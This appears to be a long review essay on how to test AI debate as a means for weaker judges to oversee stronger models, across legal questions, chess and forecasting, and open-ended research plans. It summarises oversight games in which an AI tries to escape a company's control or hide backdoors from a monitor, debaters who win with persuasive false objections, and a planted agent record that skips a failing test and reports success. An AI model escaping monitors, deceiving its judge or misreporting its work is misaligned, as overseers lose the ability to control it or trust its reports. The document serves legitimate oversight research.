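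The protocol in which debaters estimated how many raters would call a caffeine study flawed suggests a way around this problem. Alice and Bob could argue about what share of tax lawyers would call Dan a member of the household. Experimenters could find the answer by asking some tax lawyers, even if the law doesn't settle Dan's status. Unlike a judge who has to name a winner, the judge in this debate could also give Carla the true and useful answer that her status depends on how a court reads one phrase.

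### Courtroom simulations measure something else

Researchers have built many systems in which language models argue legal questions, but nearly all of this work tests whether several models together answer better than one. The judge is usually as capable as the debaters, so the results provide little evidence about whether debate can help a weaker judge oversee stronger models.

*Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) tested the format closest to debate. A plaintiff argues that the answer is yes, a defendant argues that it is no, the plaintiff replies, and a judge decides. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, played every role. The questions came from five sets, with 250 drawn from each: SARA, Japanese bar exam questions, law school exams, descriptions of privacy policies, and a non-legal set of logic problems. Average scores for this courtroom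 format, two other group formats and a single model differed by no more than 1.5 points. When the courtroom format and the single model disagreed, the courtroom format was right 47% of the time.

The courtroom format produced a different mix of errors. Wrong "no" answers made up 82% of the single model's errors but only 66% of the courtroom's. Steging and colleagues think the more polarized setup may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that the side arguing for "yes" always spoke first and last.

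One of their examples shows how easily a legal answer key could have been different. A privacy policy covers any information about a device's geographical position, and the question is whether it describes collecting WiFi location data. The answer in the key is yes. The single model answered no because the policy never mentions WiFi, while the courtroom judge accepted the plaintiff's broader reading. In another format, a critic pointed out that the answer depended on whether the people who labelled the data required an explicit mention. The critic is probably right, in which case the "correct" reading is a labelling convention.

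Nguyen and colleagues tested group discussion on the Japanese questions, with three copies of a model playing different experts. Qwen3-30B averaged 80.9% alone over three years of exams, and 88.5% when the copies had to reach a consensus. The weaker Llama 3.1 8B fell from 71.9% to 64.5%, and in tests with a third model, longer discussions lowered accuracy. The study used multiagent debate, so it doesn't test oversight by a weaker judge.

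Other systems try to predict what courts decided. In *Debate-Feedback* (2025), a judge model makes a first prediction and revises it as other models argue. *ASP2LJ* (2025) improves the models acting as lawyers by having them practise against each other. Both papers report better predictions. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) compared several methods of predicting prison terms, probation and fines. Its own detailed simulation did well, but two simpler simulations did not consistently beat plain models, perhaps because the simulated lawyers argued poorly and confused the judge. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) stages a seven-turn hearing between a prosecutor and a defender to predict whether young adults will reoffend. This forecasts a person's behaviour, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't show that the system can tell what the law requires.

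### The nearest tests with a weaker judge

Two small, informal projects did use debate to help a weaker judge, but both involved little law. *Arguing for the Truth*, by a lawyer taking a course on AI safety, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro debate with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Five of the 50 questions were about professional law, too few to show much, and the write-up gives no separate result for them.

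*AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* (2025) tested debate on invented puzzles about animals. Some rules conflict, and the puzzle states which one takes priority, much as a specific tax provision may override a general one. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had to decide whether the rules proved a conclusion, disproved it or left it unknown. It chose correctly 45.8% of the time alone and 67.5% after reading debates between copies of the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

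Part of this gain arose because the debates covered only two of the three options. Haiku alone was wrong 54.2% of the time. If half of those wrong choices were the option that the debate left out, and Haiku then guessed between the other two, its accuracy would rise to about 59% even without the arguments. It scored 59.2% when the debaters were copies of Haiku. On this rough estimate, the weaker debaters' arguments added nothing and the stronger debaters' arguments added about eight points. The accuracy of another judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, fell from 60.8% to 50.8% with the stronger debaters. In another test, where neither debater defended the truth, judges were never right, as one would expect if they had to pick a side.

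The freelancers' research on contract and evidence law with GPT-4's help is also relevant, but they had a single adviser and no opposing debater. *GRACE*, a September 2026 paper on models for Canadian law, still listed debate before a panel of judges as future work.

SARA would make a good first test. Its nine tax sections total only about 6,100 tokens, so the judge could be given all of them. The harder questions also allow for a capability gap between the debaters and the judge. Dou and colleagues picked out 35 difficult tax computations, and the best of the 2025 models they tested scored 44.4%, though with so few questions the true figure could be about 16 points higher or lower. A newer model that solves most of them could debate before a judge model that doesn't. The false answer could be the amount someone gets by missing an exception.

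Letting the debaters write programs might help too. GPT-5.1 got 15.9% of the hard computations right when it answered directly and 44.0% when it translated the statute and the facts into Prolog for a computer to run. Many of the programs ran without errors but gave the wrong amount. In a debate, an opponent could point to the line that misstates the statute, and the judge could check that line against the statute's text without doing any arithmetic.

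### What economists expect from opposing advocates

People have argued for centuries about whether courts should rely on opposing lawyers or on a neutral investigator. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts model advocates who can hide evidence but can't forge it. A sophisticated decision maker may reach the right decision with only one such advocate, by assuming the worst about anything the advocate leaves out. A naive decision maker can't make that inference, but can still reach the right decision if well-informed advocates have sufficiently opposed interests, because whenever the decision is about to go wrong, one of them gains by producing the evidence that corrects it.

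Hyun Song Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) compares an adversarial procedure, with two opposing parties, to one in which an arbitrator investigates alone. In his model, the adversarial procedure does better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. This is because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on a party that would probably have found favourable evidence if there were any, and treat that party's silence as a sign that there was none.

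Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole ask in *Advocates* (1999) who will make the effort to search for evidence. Suppose an investigator can be rewarded only according to the final decision. An investigator who finds strong evidence for one side has changed the decision and earned a reward. Finding equally strong evidence for the other side would cancel it out, and the outcome would look the same as if nobody had searched. So the investigator has a reason to stop after finding evidence for one side. With two advocates, each is paid to keep looking for evidence for their own side.

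These models support using debate when the difficulty is finding the right clause or precedent in a mass of legal material, since a debater can't forge a published statute. They don't help much with Carla's second case, in which all the evidence is available and the dispute is about what it means. They also assume that the decision maker understands the evidence once somebody presents it.

The experiments are less one-sided than the theory. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Allan Lind, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker had law students investigate a case either for one client or for both sides. Students whose client had the weaker case searched harder, so the evidence the judge saw made the case look more evenly balanced than it was. AI debate could have the same fault, because it gives both sides the same number of words even if forty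 precedents favour one and two favour the other.

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues, 2000) found that adversarial questioning uncovered hidden facts better when the opponent had some clue about them, while inquisitorial questioning did better when only one party knew anything about them. That fits the results on code, where a critic was useful only if it could spot errors that the judge would miss.

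### Does the better advocate win?

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much a verdict depends on who is arguing, with language models as both advocates and judges. It used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judge setups, built from about a dozen models, read one argument from each side and named a winner. Because experts had split on these cases, there was no answer key, so the experiment does not measure system accuracy or oversight.

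For each pair of advocates, they calculated

persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so a judge who ignored the advocates' skill should favour neither advocate. If one advocate wins 75% of the time, persuadability is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairings, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

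The lower averages are less worrying than they look because luck accounts for part of them. The formula counts a lead in either direction, so it gives a positive average even when the advocates are equally good. With about 100 trials per pair, the luckier of two equal advocates would win about 54% of the time. Luck doesn't explain the whole effect, though, since every judge's result was statistically significant.

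Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order of the arguments for the most unequal pair. Separately, they gave judges a single argument against the verdict the judges had reached unaided. The table shows four of the judges.

| Judge | Stronger advocate wins | Verdict changes when order is reversed | Verdict changes after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (long reasoning) | 60.3% | 18% | 11% |
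| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 60.8% | 17% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B (with reasoning) | 69.5% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 58.9% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano seems to have been unable to tell good arguments from bad ones, since most of its verdicts changed with the order of the arguments. That makes it look like the judge that skilled advocates influence least. Qwen3-32B accepted nearly any argument presented alone, much as judges often do with a consultant, but its verdicts were far more stable when both sides were presented. Reporting only how often the stronger advocate won would miss both facts.

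A judge should also be open to better arguments. When one copy of a model knew the arguments from the real case and another copy didn't, the informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. Some of the stronger advocates' success may therefore have come from better legal points, but nobody can tell how much without an answer key.

The usual reply to the objection is that AI debaters can be copies of the same model, so neither side has a more skilled advocate. This removes the inequality that Suttle and Lillis created on purpose. But equally skilled debaters can still perform unequally in a particular debate. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that their human judges got wrong and blamed most of the errors on the debater arguing for the correct answer, who had usually chosen poor quotations. One side may also be easier to argue. Experimenters can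 at least run every debate in both orders and set aside verdicts that change, though with GPT-5-nano they would lose more than half of the verdicts.

The other common reply is to require citations that can be checked. Law is well suited to this, because a program could check the wording of a quotation, as in the reading experiments, and perhaps whether a statute is still in force. Some legal AI systems already do part of this. *LabourCrew* (2026) describes one, L-MARS, which uses a separate agent to check that answers are faithful to their sources. But an accurate quotation can still mislead, because it may come from a dissenting judge or from a remark that had no bearing on the decision.

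A judge model may not notice the difference between a sound legal argument and a flawed one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct analysis, then graded answers that other models had written for a Polish legal exam. It gave very high marks for the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic, while human examiners found numerous legal and logical weaknesses in the same answers. A debater could therefore win over such a judge with flawed reasoning, without inventing any citations.

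## Can debate be tested on strategic scenarios?

Yes, but the most dependable answer keys for strategic questions come from games such as chess. The events that settle forecasts depend a lot on luck, and in a simulation somebody has to decide what would have happened. Apart from a few informal games, no published experiment seems to have had AI systems or people debate strategic choices before a weaker judge.

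A scenario is strategic if the best choice depends on what others will do. A shop owner who cuts prices will gain customers if a rival does nothing, but will probably lose money if the rival cuts prices too. It may also take a long time to learn whether a choice was right, or we may never learn. If a country strengthens its defences and nobody attacks, the defences may have deterred an attack, or perhaps nobody was planning one.

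### Three possible answer keys

A chess engine is a program that searches through possible sequences of moves and rates the position, usually in pawns. A rating of +2 means that White's advantage is worth about two extra pawns. The best engines play far better than any person, and their ratings account for the opponent's strongest replies.

A chess engine's rating of a position can change when the engine searches further ahead. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a position that the engine Stockfish first rated at about 6.4 pawns in Black's favour. A deeper search found that Black could force checkmate in eight moves. Black is winning either way, so an experimenter could safely ask who is ahead. Asking which of two nearly equal moves is better would be riskier, because a deeper search might reverse their order. *ChessQA* (2025) avoids fine distinctions by asking models to choose among five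 ratings that are two pawns apart.

Experimenters can grade a forecast against what eventually happens, but people sometimes dispute what happened. On Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events, holders of a digital token vote on contested results. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that advanced models with access to public information mostly agreed with the final rulings. However, the models couldn't tell from a question's rules whether its result would be disputed, so experimenters may struggle to screen out disputed questions in advance.

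In a simulation, the players say what they will do and an adjudicator decides what happens. This works for situations that have never occurred, but the answer key is only as good as the adjudicator's judgment.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Suppose two debaters argue about whether a rival shop will match a price cut, and the available evidence makes this 70% likely. A judge who sides with "yes" has judged well but will still be wrong 30% of the time. A judge who was fooled into saying "no" will be right in those same cases.

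If every question is like this one, and the judge picks the better-supported side in a share q of the debates, then

measured accuracy = 0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q)

Suppose judges pick the better-supported side 60% of the time alone and 75% of the time after a debate. If the better-supported side turns out wrong 30% of the time through bad luck, the judges' measured accuracy rises only from 54% to 60%, a gain of 6 points instead of 15.

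To have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point gain at the 5% significance level, an experimenter with a perfect answer key would need about 150 questions under each condition. An experimenter who used outcomes as the key would need about 1,060. Using the same questions under both conditions would probably lower both numbers, but the second would still be much larger than the first.

Scoring the judge's probabilities doesn't help much. Suppose the true probability is always 70%, and a judge says 60% alone and 70% after a debate. The Brier score, the measure used in the COVID-19 study, would improve by only 0.01 on average. Detecting this would take about 660 resolved questions, even if the judge's probabilities before and after the debate were recorded for each one.

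These figures also assume that the questions are independent. Twenty questions about one election may all depend on the same unexpected event, so they provide much less information than twenty unrelated ones. Experimenters can't simply use thousands of old questions either, because a model may have learned the outcomes in training, and with new questions they have to wait for the outcomes.

### Debating forecasts and policies

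Most research in which models argue about forecasts aims to improve the forecasts and doesn't use a weaker judge. In one prompt from *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a single model makes the strongest case for a high probability and then attacks its own case. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) has models read two other forecasters' reasoning and decide whether to change their estimates, which is a form of multiagent debate.

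*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives the models different evidence because of a theoretical result by Choi and colleagues. They proved that, under a simple model of how beliefs change, discussion doesn't improve expected accuracy when all participants start with the same input. This doesn't rule out debate as oversight, because the proof is about participants who update on one another's answers. A weaker judge could still learn from stronger debaters who understand the evidence better.

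Instead of waiting for outcomes, researchers can grade the reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) has a model rate forecasts on five aspects, including the choice of sources and whether the prediction follows from the argument. People rated 170 of the predictions using the same criteria, and their average scores differed from the model's by less than half a point on a scale that goes up to 4. This suggests people and the model applied the criteria similarly. But a debater who was good at making weak evidence sound convincing might fool both.

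Policy questions are harder still, because once a country adopts one policy, no one can observe what the alternative would have done. In *LLM-judged policy debates*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a procedure for debating them but reports no results. Two debaters and a language model each state a position on a policy claim. Over three cycles, the debaters submit analyses of up to about 2,000 words that cite experts, and the model responds and revises its position.

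Hanson expects the model to start from conventional wisdom and to revise its conclusions when the debaters point out expert findings that conflict with it. One reader objected that debaters would look for magic phrases that sway the model. Another disputed Hanson's claim that people are less likely to accuse models of political bias. A trial could easily show that the model revises its conclusions, but showing that the new conclusions are closer to the truth would require knowing the correct answers.

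### Four oversight games

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between an overseer and an adversary. Language models played both roles in four games.

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret opponent among them through discussion and voting. The villagers are the overseers.
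- In Debate, the overseer is the judge of a three-round debate.
- In Backdoor Code, the adversary hides a flaw in a program, and the overseer has to say whether the program contains one.
- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company's control, and a monitoring system tries to prevent it.

Each model received two Elo scores per game, one as overseer and one as adversary. Elo scores come from chess and turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning:

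overseer's chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((adversary's score − overseer's score) ÷ 400))

With equal scores, each side wins half the time. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and his co-authors then related these scores to general ability, which they measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They assumed that a model's score stays flat until the model is able enough to play the game at all, rises linearly with general ability until further ability stops helping, and then levels off.

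One test used a simple game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The weakest models did about equally badly, and scores levelled off once models had discovered the winning strategy.

The researchers used the fitted lines to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the steps' probabilities of success are multiplied together. The table shows the estimates for a final adversary 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

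| Game | Estimated success of nested oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The study included a war game but tested debate in a separate game, played on 20 questions from each of four sets that earlier experiments had used: TruthfulQA, BoolQ, QuALITY and PrOntoQA. It therefore provides no evidence about how well debate works on strategic scenarios.

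The 51.7% is also less impressive than it looks next to the other figures, because a judge who guesses at random wins Debate half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. All four estimates are extrapolations to a gap of 400 points in general ability, since the strongest model in the study was only 274 points above the weakest.

Comparing scores across models of different ability is more informative. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. The exception was BoolQ, where ability made little difference in either role. The overall pattern is encouraging, but it doesn't show that judges learned anything from the debates, because a more capable judge would also do better without a debate.

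### When a model decides the outcome

The war game shows the problem with adjudicators. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that was also one of the players, narrated the game. In each simulated month, both sides submitted five actions and the narrator described what happened. After five months, it decided whether the AI system had escaped. Each pair of models played 50 times.

More capable models did better as monitors but hardly better as the system trying to escape. Engels and colleagues suggest this may be because the models used similar strategies. The narrator may also have been unable to tell a good plan from a mediocre one. The researchers told it to be strict, but this made little difference.

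The narrator also had storytelling habits. For example, the same invented scientist, apparently borrowed from a character on a chatbot site, appeared in 12% of the transcripts. Running the game more often would reduce the effect of chance but not of these habits, so if the narrator tends to favour exciting plans, the results will still be biased towards them.

An experimenter who wanted to use such rulings as an answer key could first give the same plans to several adjudicators, including people who know the subject. Plans on which they disagree would make poor test questions. Agreement is weaker evidence if the adjudicators are all language models, since they may make the same errors. Even with a perfect adjudicator, the experimenter would need to replay the same plans many times to learn which is better, because who wins a single run depends partly on luck.

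### Deception Chess

In autumn 2023, members of the forum LessWrong began an informal series of games called Deception Chess. A weak player, advised by three stronger players, faced a chess program. Two of the advisers secretly wanted the weak player to lose. The games were meant to test whether someone can benefit from expert advice when some of the experts are lying.

The organiser published two games, and the player who won was worse at working out whom to trust than the one who lost. In the first game, the player won but thought one of the liars was 70% likely to be the honest adviser. In the second, a beginner lost but was sure that one of the liars was lying and, after learning that there were two, named the other with 90% confidence.

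The course of the games explains how this could happen. In the first, the liars mostly recommended good moves early on to gain trust. Once, the honest adviser suggested a mistake and a liar talked the player out of it. In the second game, the beginner was running out of time and made the decisive blunder even though the honest adviser had called it horrible. A whole game contains dozens of decisions, so the result is weak evidence about any one of them. One reader suggested instead using single moves that strong players agree on but weak players don't.

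Richard Willis's *AI debate* (2023) tested debate on two strategic positions. Willis wrote the arguments for both sides himself, posing as pairs of AI systems, and forum readers judged the debates.

The first position was a poor choice, as Willis acknowledged, because the two moves were too close in strength. Three readers, one of them a strong player rated 2100, all chose the slightly weaker move. The weakest of the three, who estimated their own rating at about 1450, had at first favoured the better move. This reader lost faith in the side defending it because the analysis was too long to follow and seemed to miss a good reply. An engine later confirmed that the analysis had missed the best reply, so an honest debater lost the debate because of its own mistake.

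In the second position, White could advance a pawn by one square, which left White two pawns ahead according to the engine, or by two squares, which left White two pawns behind. The same reader questioned both sides at length and chose the two-square advance with 75% confidence. The dishonest side had mentioned Black's best reply, a pawn capture, and claimed it failed because White would win material. The reader checked other replies but never asked the honest side about that one. Afterwards, even with an engine's help, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning after six more moves by each side.

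The two sides answered the judge's questions but not each other, so this resembled double consultancy rather than a full debate. Willis thought that asking the honest side about the capture would have exposed the disagreement, though the judge might still have believed the wrong side. An opponent allowed to reply could have raised the capture without being asked.

Willis also ran into a problem that any strategic debate will face when the debaters are more capable than the judge. The right move depends on exact sequences that a weak judge can't follow, and general principles, such as keeping the king safe, can support either side. In theory, the debaters solve this by continuing the disputed sequence until they reach a position the judge can assess. In chess, that position may be many moves away, and a long enough debate would require playing out the whole game.

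### A chess experiment that could work

Chess could still be a useful test if the experimenter chose the positions carefully and ran a proper debate. *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed* (2024) comes close to this setup. It gives a model two candidate moves, explains the strategy and tactics behind each, and asks which is better. Adding debaters and a comparison with direct answering would make it a test of oversight.

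1. The experimenter collects positions in which the engine rates one move at least two pawns better than another that players at the judge's level often choose. A second, deeper search removes positions where the difference shrinks.
2. The judge, a club player or a language model that plays badly, sees the board and the two moves and says how likely each is to be the better one. This is the direct-answering baseline.
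3. Two debaters, both much stronger than the judge, each defend one move for three rounds. They can quote sequences of up to four moves by each side and reply to each other's sequences.
4. A program checks that the quoted moves are legal and shows the resulting positions on a board, so that the judge doesn't have to imagine them.
5. The judge gives new probabilities, and the experimenter compares the verdict with the engine's choice.

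Other judges would see the same positions under consultancy, and each debate would run in both orders.

In Willis's second position, the debater for the two-square advance claims that Black's capture loses material. The opponent's reply can accept this, but it would need to continue the sequence until Black's advantage is easier to see. If four moves aren't enough, the opponent can start the next sequence where the last one ended.

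A program could also check simple claims about the board. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) breaks chess commentary into small claims and tests each with software tools, treating a claim as false only if a tool directly contradicts it. In a debate, such checks would serve the same purpose as verified quotations in the reading experiments. They can confirm that a knight attacks a rook, but not that Black's attack is too strong to stop. They must also exclude the engine's ratings, which would reveal the answer to the judge.

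Language models can serve as both debaters if they understand chess well enough, and *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) is about building such models. An experimenter could instead give ordinary models an engine's analysis. But a reader of the Deception Chess games pointed out that engines are better suited to honest advice, because they find the best moves and not the most convincing bad ones. Debate might then seem to work only because the dishonest debater had worse tools. Training the debaters on the judge's verdicts would make the test harder.

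With an answer key this reliable, about 150 judgments under each condition would be enough to detect a rise in judges' accuracy from 60% to 75%. The experimenter could then vary how far ahead the judge has to look. If debate helps when the better move wins a piece within three moves but not when its advantage takes fifteen moves to appear, that would suggest long plans are a poor subject for debate, even when both debaters understand them.

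Success with debate on chess questions would show that a weak judge can follow arguments about how an opponent will reply. But both chess players see the whole board and want opposite things, and the engine rates moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. A real rival may have secret plans, share some interests with the other side or make a mistake. Poker would be a natural next step, because players hide their cards, and programs can estimate a bet's average result over the hands an opponent might hold. That average would give the experimenter an answer key that doesn't depend on which card comes next.

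## How can judges be scored on open-ended work that has no answer key?

People most need help overseeing research plans, long reports and the work that AI agents do over days, none of which comes with an answer key. A chess engine can rate a move and a court eventually rules on a case, but there may never be a record that shows whether a plan was mediocre. Experimenters can make a key by planting an error in the work, asking experts to grade it, or holding back a result they already know. They can also do without a key and check whether repeated debates reach the same verdict. Planted errors come closest to testing what a judge has to do, though they leave out much of it.

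Suppose a school district asks an AI system to plan a study of whether a tutoring program improves children's reading. Two debaters argue about whether the 30-page plan is sound, and the judge is a district official who has never studied statistics.

### Planting an error in sound work

The experimenter starts with a plan that specialists have checked and adds one flaw. In the original plan, a lottery decides which children get tutoring. The altered plan compares children whose parents signed them up with children whose parents didn't. Parents who sign up may also read more with their children at home, so the study could credit tutoring for gains that came from the reading. Some officials judge the original plan and others judge the altered one. The same method works for an agent's records. The experimenter could insert a step where the agent skips a failing test and reports success.

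Experimenters need to ask a judge what is wrong with a plan as well as whether it is flawed, because a correct verdict doesn't show that the judge found the error. In a test with 50 plans that contain a planted error and 50 that don't, one judge might reject 40 of the flawed plans but name the error in only 15 of them, and also reject 20 sound plans. A second judge might reject 30 flawed plans, name the error every time, and reject 10 sound ones. Both are 70% accurate, but the first often rejects plans out of general suspicion, without finding an error.

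Planted errors can mislead in several ways. As with planted bugs in code, the original may have a fault that nobody recorded, and a judge who correctly reports it loses a point. The alteration may also leave traces. If page 20 still mentions the lottery, the official can spot the contradiction without understanding why a lottery matters, so it's safer to rewrite both versions in full. A plan can also be poor without containing an error. It might use a reading test that barely measures comprehension, or cost more than the answer is worth. It might also lack good ideas, a weakness that can't be introduced by changing one paragraph.

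### Solutions with known flaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI-26, provides five datasets of long solutions, with experts' notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. These solutions answer set questions, so they are less open-ended than a research plan, but judging them still requires finding a fault in a long argument.

The flaws have different origins. In the medical dataset, models made all the errors, on exam questions the researchers had chosen to trip them up. For the science dataset, experts wrote flawed solutions to GPQA questions. For mathematics, models wrote both correct and deliberately flawed solutions. The programming dataset consists of models' arguments for and against particular programs, with programmers' notes on what is wrong with the arguments. In the fifth dataset, experts went through solutions in law, surgery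 and Lojban and marked each sentence.

Recchia and colleagues gave eight models two tasks. Each model first had to classify a solution as correct or flawed. If the solution was flawed, the model also had to identify the error the expert had recorded, and a Claude model decided whether the two descriptions matched. The table gives the best score any model reached on each task.

| Dataset | Correct or flawed (F1) | Identifies the error | Reference score for identifying the error |
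|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 0.94 | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| Science (GPQA) | 0.80 | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3, shown both solutions) |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3, shown both solutions) |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 76.8% | 59.6% (human expert) |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 81.9% | 84.6% (majority of three clinicians) |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 86.6% | 86.7% (one expert) |

The F1 scores look better than they are because this version of F1 gives credit only for recognising correct solutions. A judge who called every science solution correct would score 0.67, not far below the best model's 0.80. The same approach would score 0.44 on the medical questions, where the clinician scored 0.55.

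Spotting a flawed solution and explaining the flaw turned out to be partly separate skills. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. A debate experiment that used GPT-4o as the judge and recorded only its verdicts would not reveal this weakness.

The hardest test used arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason, such as correctly calling a program faulty but blaming a line that works. The best model identified the problem with such arguments 40.1% of the time, and the human reference score was 26.4%. Both scores probably understate skill, because two programmers can describe the same muddled argument differently and both be reasonable. Even so, models and people often missed subtle errors in arguments that reached the right verdict. This matters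 for debate because a critic can win with a false objection to a program that is actually faulty. The verdict matches the answer key, so training would reward the false objection.

These scores help experimenters choose which models to test, but they don't show whether debate helps, because the models worked alone. On several tasks, Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest model, and others did clearly better without reaching the top score. Llama could be the judge and one of the better models could debate, with the experts' notes as the answer key.

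The notes could also help experimenters work out why debate fails. If judges become less accurate as the questions get harder, they may be finding the debates harder to follow, or the debaters may be winning more often with objections that sound good but aren't true. The second is more worrying, because training would then reward dishonesty. Experimenters can't tell which explanation is right from the verdicts alone, but if they know where the real flaw is, they can check whether the winning critic pointed to it.

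Recchia and colleagues caution that the errors may not resemble those of a model that is trying to deceive or has been trained to win debates. Such a model would presumably choose errors that its judge tends to miss. In a preliminary research note from November 2026, judges with debate were little or no better at spotting flawed research code than judges working alone.

### Asking a panel of experts

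The experimenter could leave the tutoring plan unchanged, ask five education researchers whether the district should use it, and score the official's answer against the majority's. This covers the weaknesses that nobody can plant, such as a dull question or a poor choice of reading test. But it measures agreement with experts, who often disagree with one another.

Peer review gives an idea of how often expert judgments can be wrong. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of them. If each paper had a right decision and each committee found it independently with the same probability, that probability would be about 85%. A perfect judge scored against one of the committees would then appear to be wrong about 15% of the time. If the committees shared some of their mistakes, they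 were less reliable than this.

Researchers often deal with disagreement by dropping the disputed items. Recchia and colleagues' annotators marked 222 of the 319 medical solutions and 120 of the 192 Lojban solutions as reliable enough to use. For the sentence-by-sentence datasets, the researchers also left out sentences on which the experts had no majority view. This is sensible when the aim is a clean answer key. But most research plans may be disputed, and the disputed plans are the ones a district would want debated.

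It may be better for the answer key to record how much experts disagree. If three of five researchers approve a plan, the judge could estimate that share instead of answering yes or no, as in the proposed debate about how many tax lawyers would accept an interpretation. A judge who says 60% would score better than one who is certain either way.

A panel's grades can also be wrong when the debaters know more than its members. If a debater finds a real fault that all five researchers overlooked, the official who believes the debater will be marked wrong. The experimenter can show the panel the debate and ask for new grades, but its members then face the same persuasive arguments as the official. It is safer to give a new panel the specific objection, without saying who raised it or who won the debate, and as much time as its members need to check it.

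### Holding back a known result

Sometimes the answer exists but the judge hasn't seen it. Suppose another district has already run the tutoring study but not yet published it. The debaters read the plan and argue about whether reading scores rose by a meaningful amount, the official decides, and the experimenter checks that decision against the study's results. As with forecasts, the answer key doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the arguments, but here the experimenter doesn't have to wait for the outcome.

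This scores how well the official predicts a result, which is different from how well they recognise a good plan. A careful study may find that tutoring did nothing, while a careless one may find a large gain because of which parents signed up. An official who trusted the careless plan would then have predicted its result correctly.

Experimenters can score judges on something closer to soundness by withholding the result of a replication, a second study that repeats the first. The debaters argue over whether the original finding will replicate. But a replication can fail by chance. If replications have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, one in five will miss it, and a judge who rightly trusted the finding will be marked wrong.

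The choice of studies matters too. People are more likely to finish and write up a study that worked, so "yes, it worked" may be the right answer to 80% of the questions. A judge who always said yes would then score 80% without reading the debate. The studies also need results that the debaters don't know from their training data and can't guess from the researchers' earlier work.

### Running the debate again

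Without an answer key, an experimenter can hold a debate on the same question 20 times, with new arguments and a different official as judge each time. If the question has one right answer and the verdicts split 14 to 6, at least six of the officials were wrong. The share of verdicts in the minority, averaged over many questions, is therefore a lower limit on the error rate. This check can identify bad procedures, but it can't show that a procedure is good, because all 20 officials may be wrong together.

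Suppose the officials must choose between two versions of the tutoring study. One follows 5,000 children whose parents chose whether to sign them up. The other follows 400 children and uses a lottery. The debater for the larger study keeps mentioning its size, and most officials believe a bigger study is always better. The opponent explains that adding more children from keen families makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the effect of keen parents. This is correct but takes some thought to understand, and 19 of the 20 officials choose the larger study, so their verdicts are 95% consistent but only 5% accurate.

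Switching the order of the speakers or changing the wording wouldn't reveal the problem, because the mistake comes from what the officials believe about size. Debate training could make the problem worse. A debater rewarded by these officials would learn to mention size in every debate, and the verdicts would become more consistent but less accurate. Something similar happened in the mathematics experiments, where a critic with no word limit soon won on almost every problem.

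Agreement within a panel is no safer. Carro and colleagues found that copies of one model became less accurate on short statements about science and technology when they had to reach a consensus. The researchers caution that they did not test long tasks or multi-step reasoning, according to *Investigación de la UBA*, a report on the study in the newspaper El Cronista. Shared mistakes could be more or less common in that kind of work, and an experimenter couldn't find out which by repeating the debate.

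A consistency check works better when combined with a small set of plans that contain planted errors. If the officials agree on nearly everything but miss most of the planted errors, their agreement on the other plans is weak evidence that their judgments are correct.

### Questions with no correct answer

The district may also have to decide whether to spend money on tutoring or on music lessons. Debaters can settle some of the facts that matter to this choice, such as what each program costs. But two people who agree on all the facts can still want different things for their children, and no expert or withheld file can show that one of them is mistaken.

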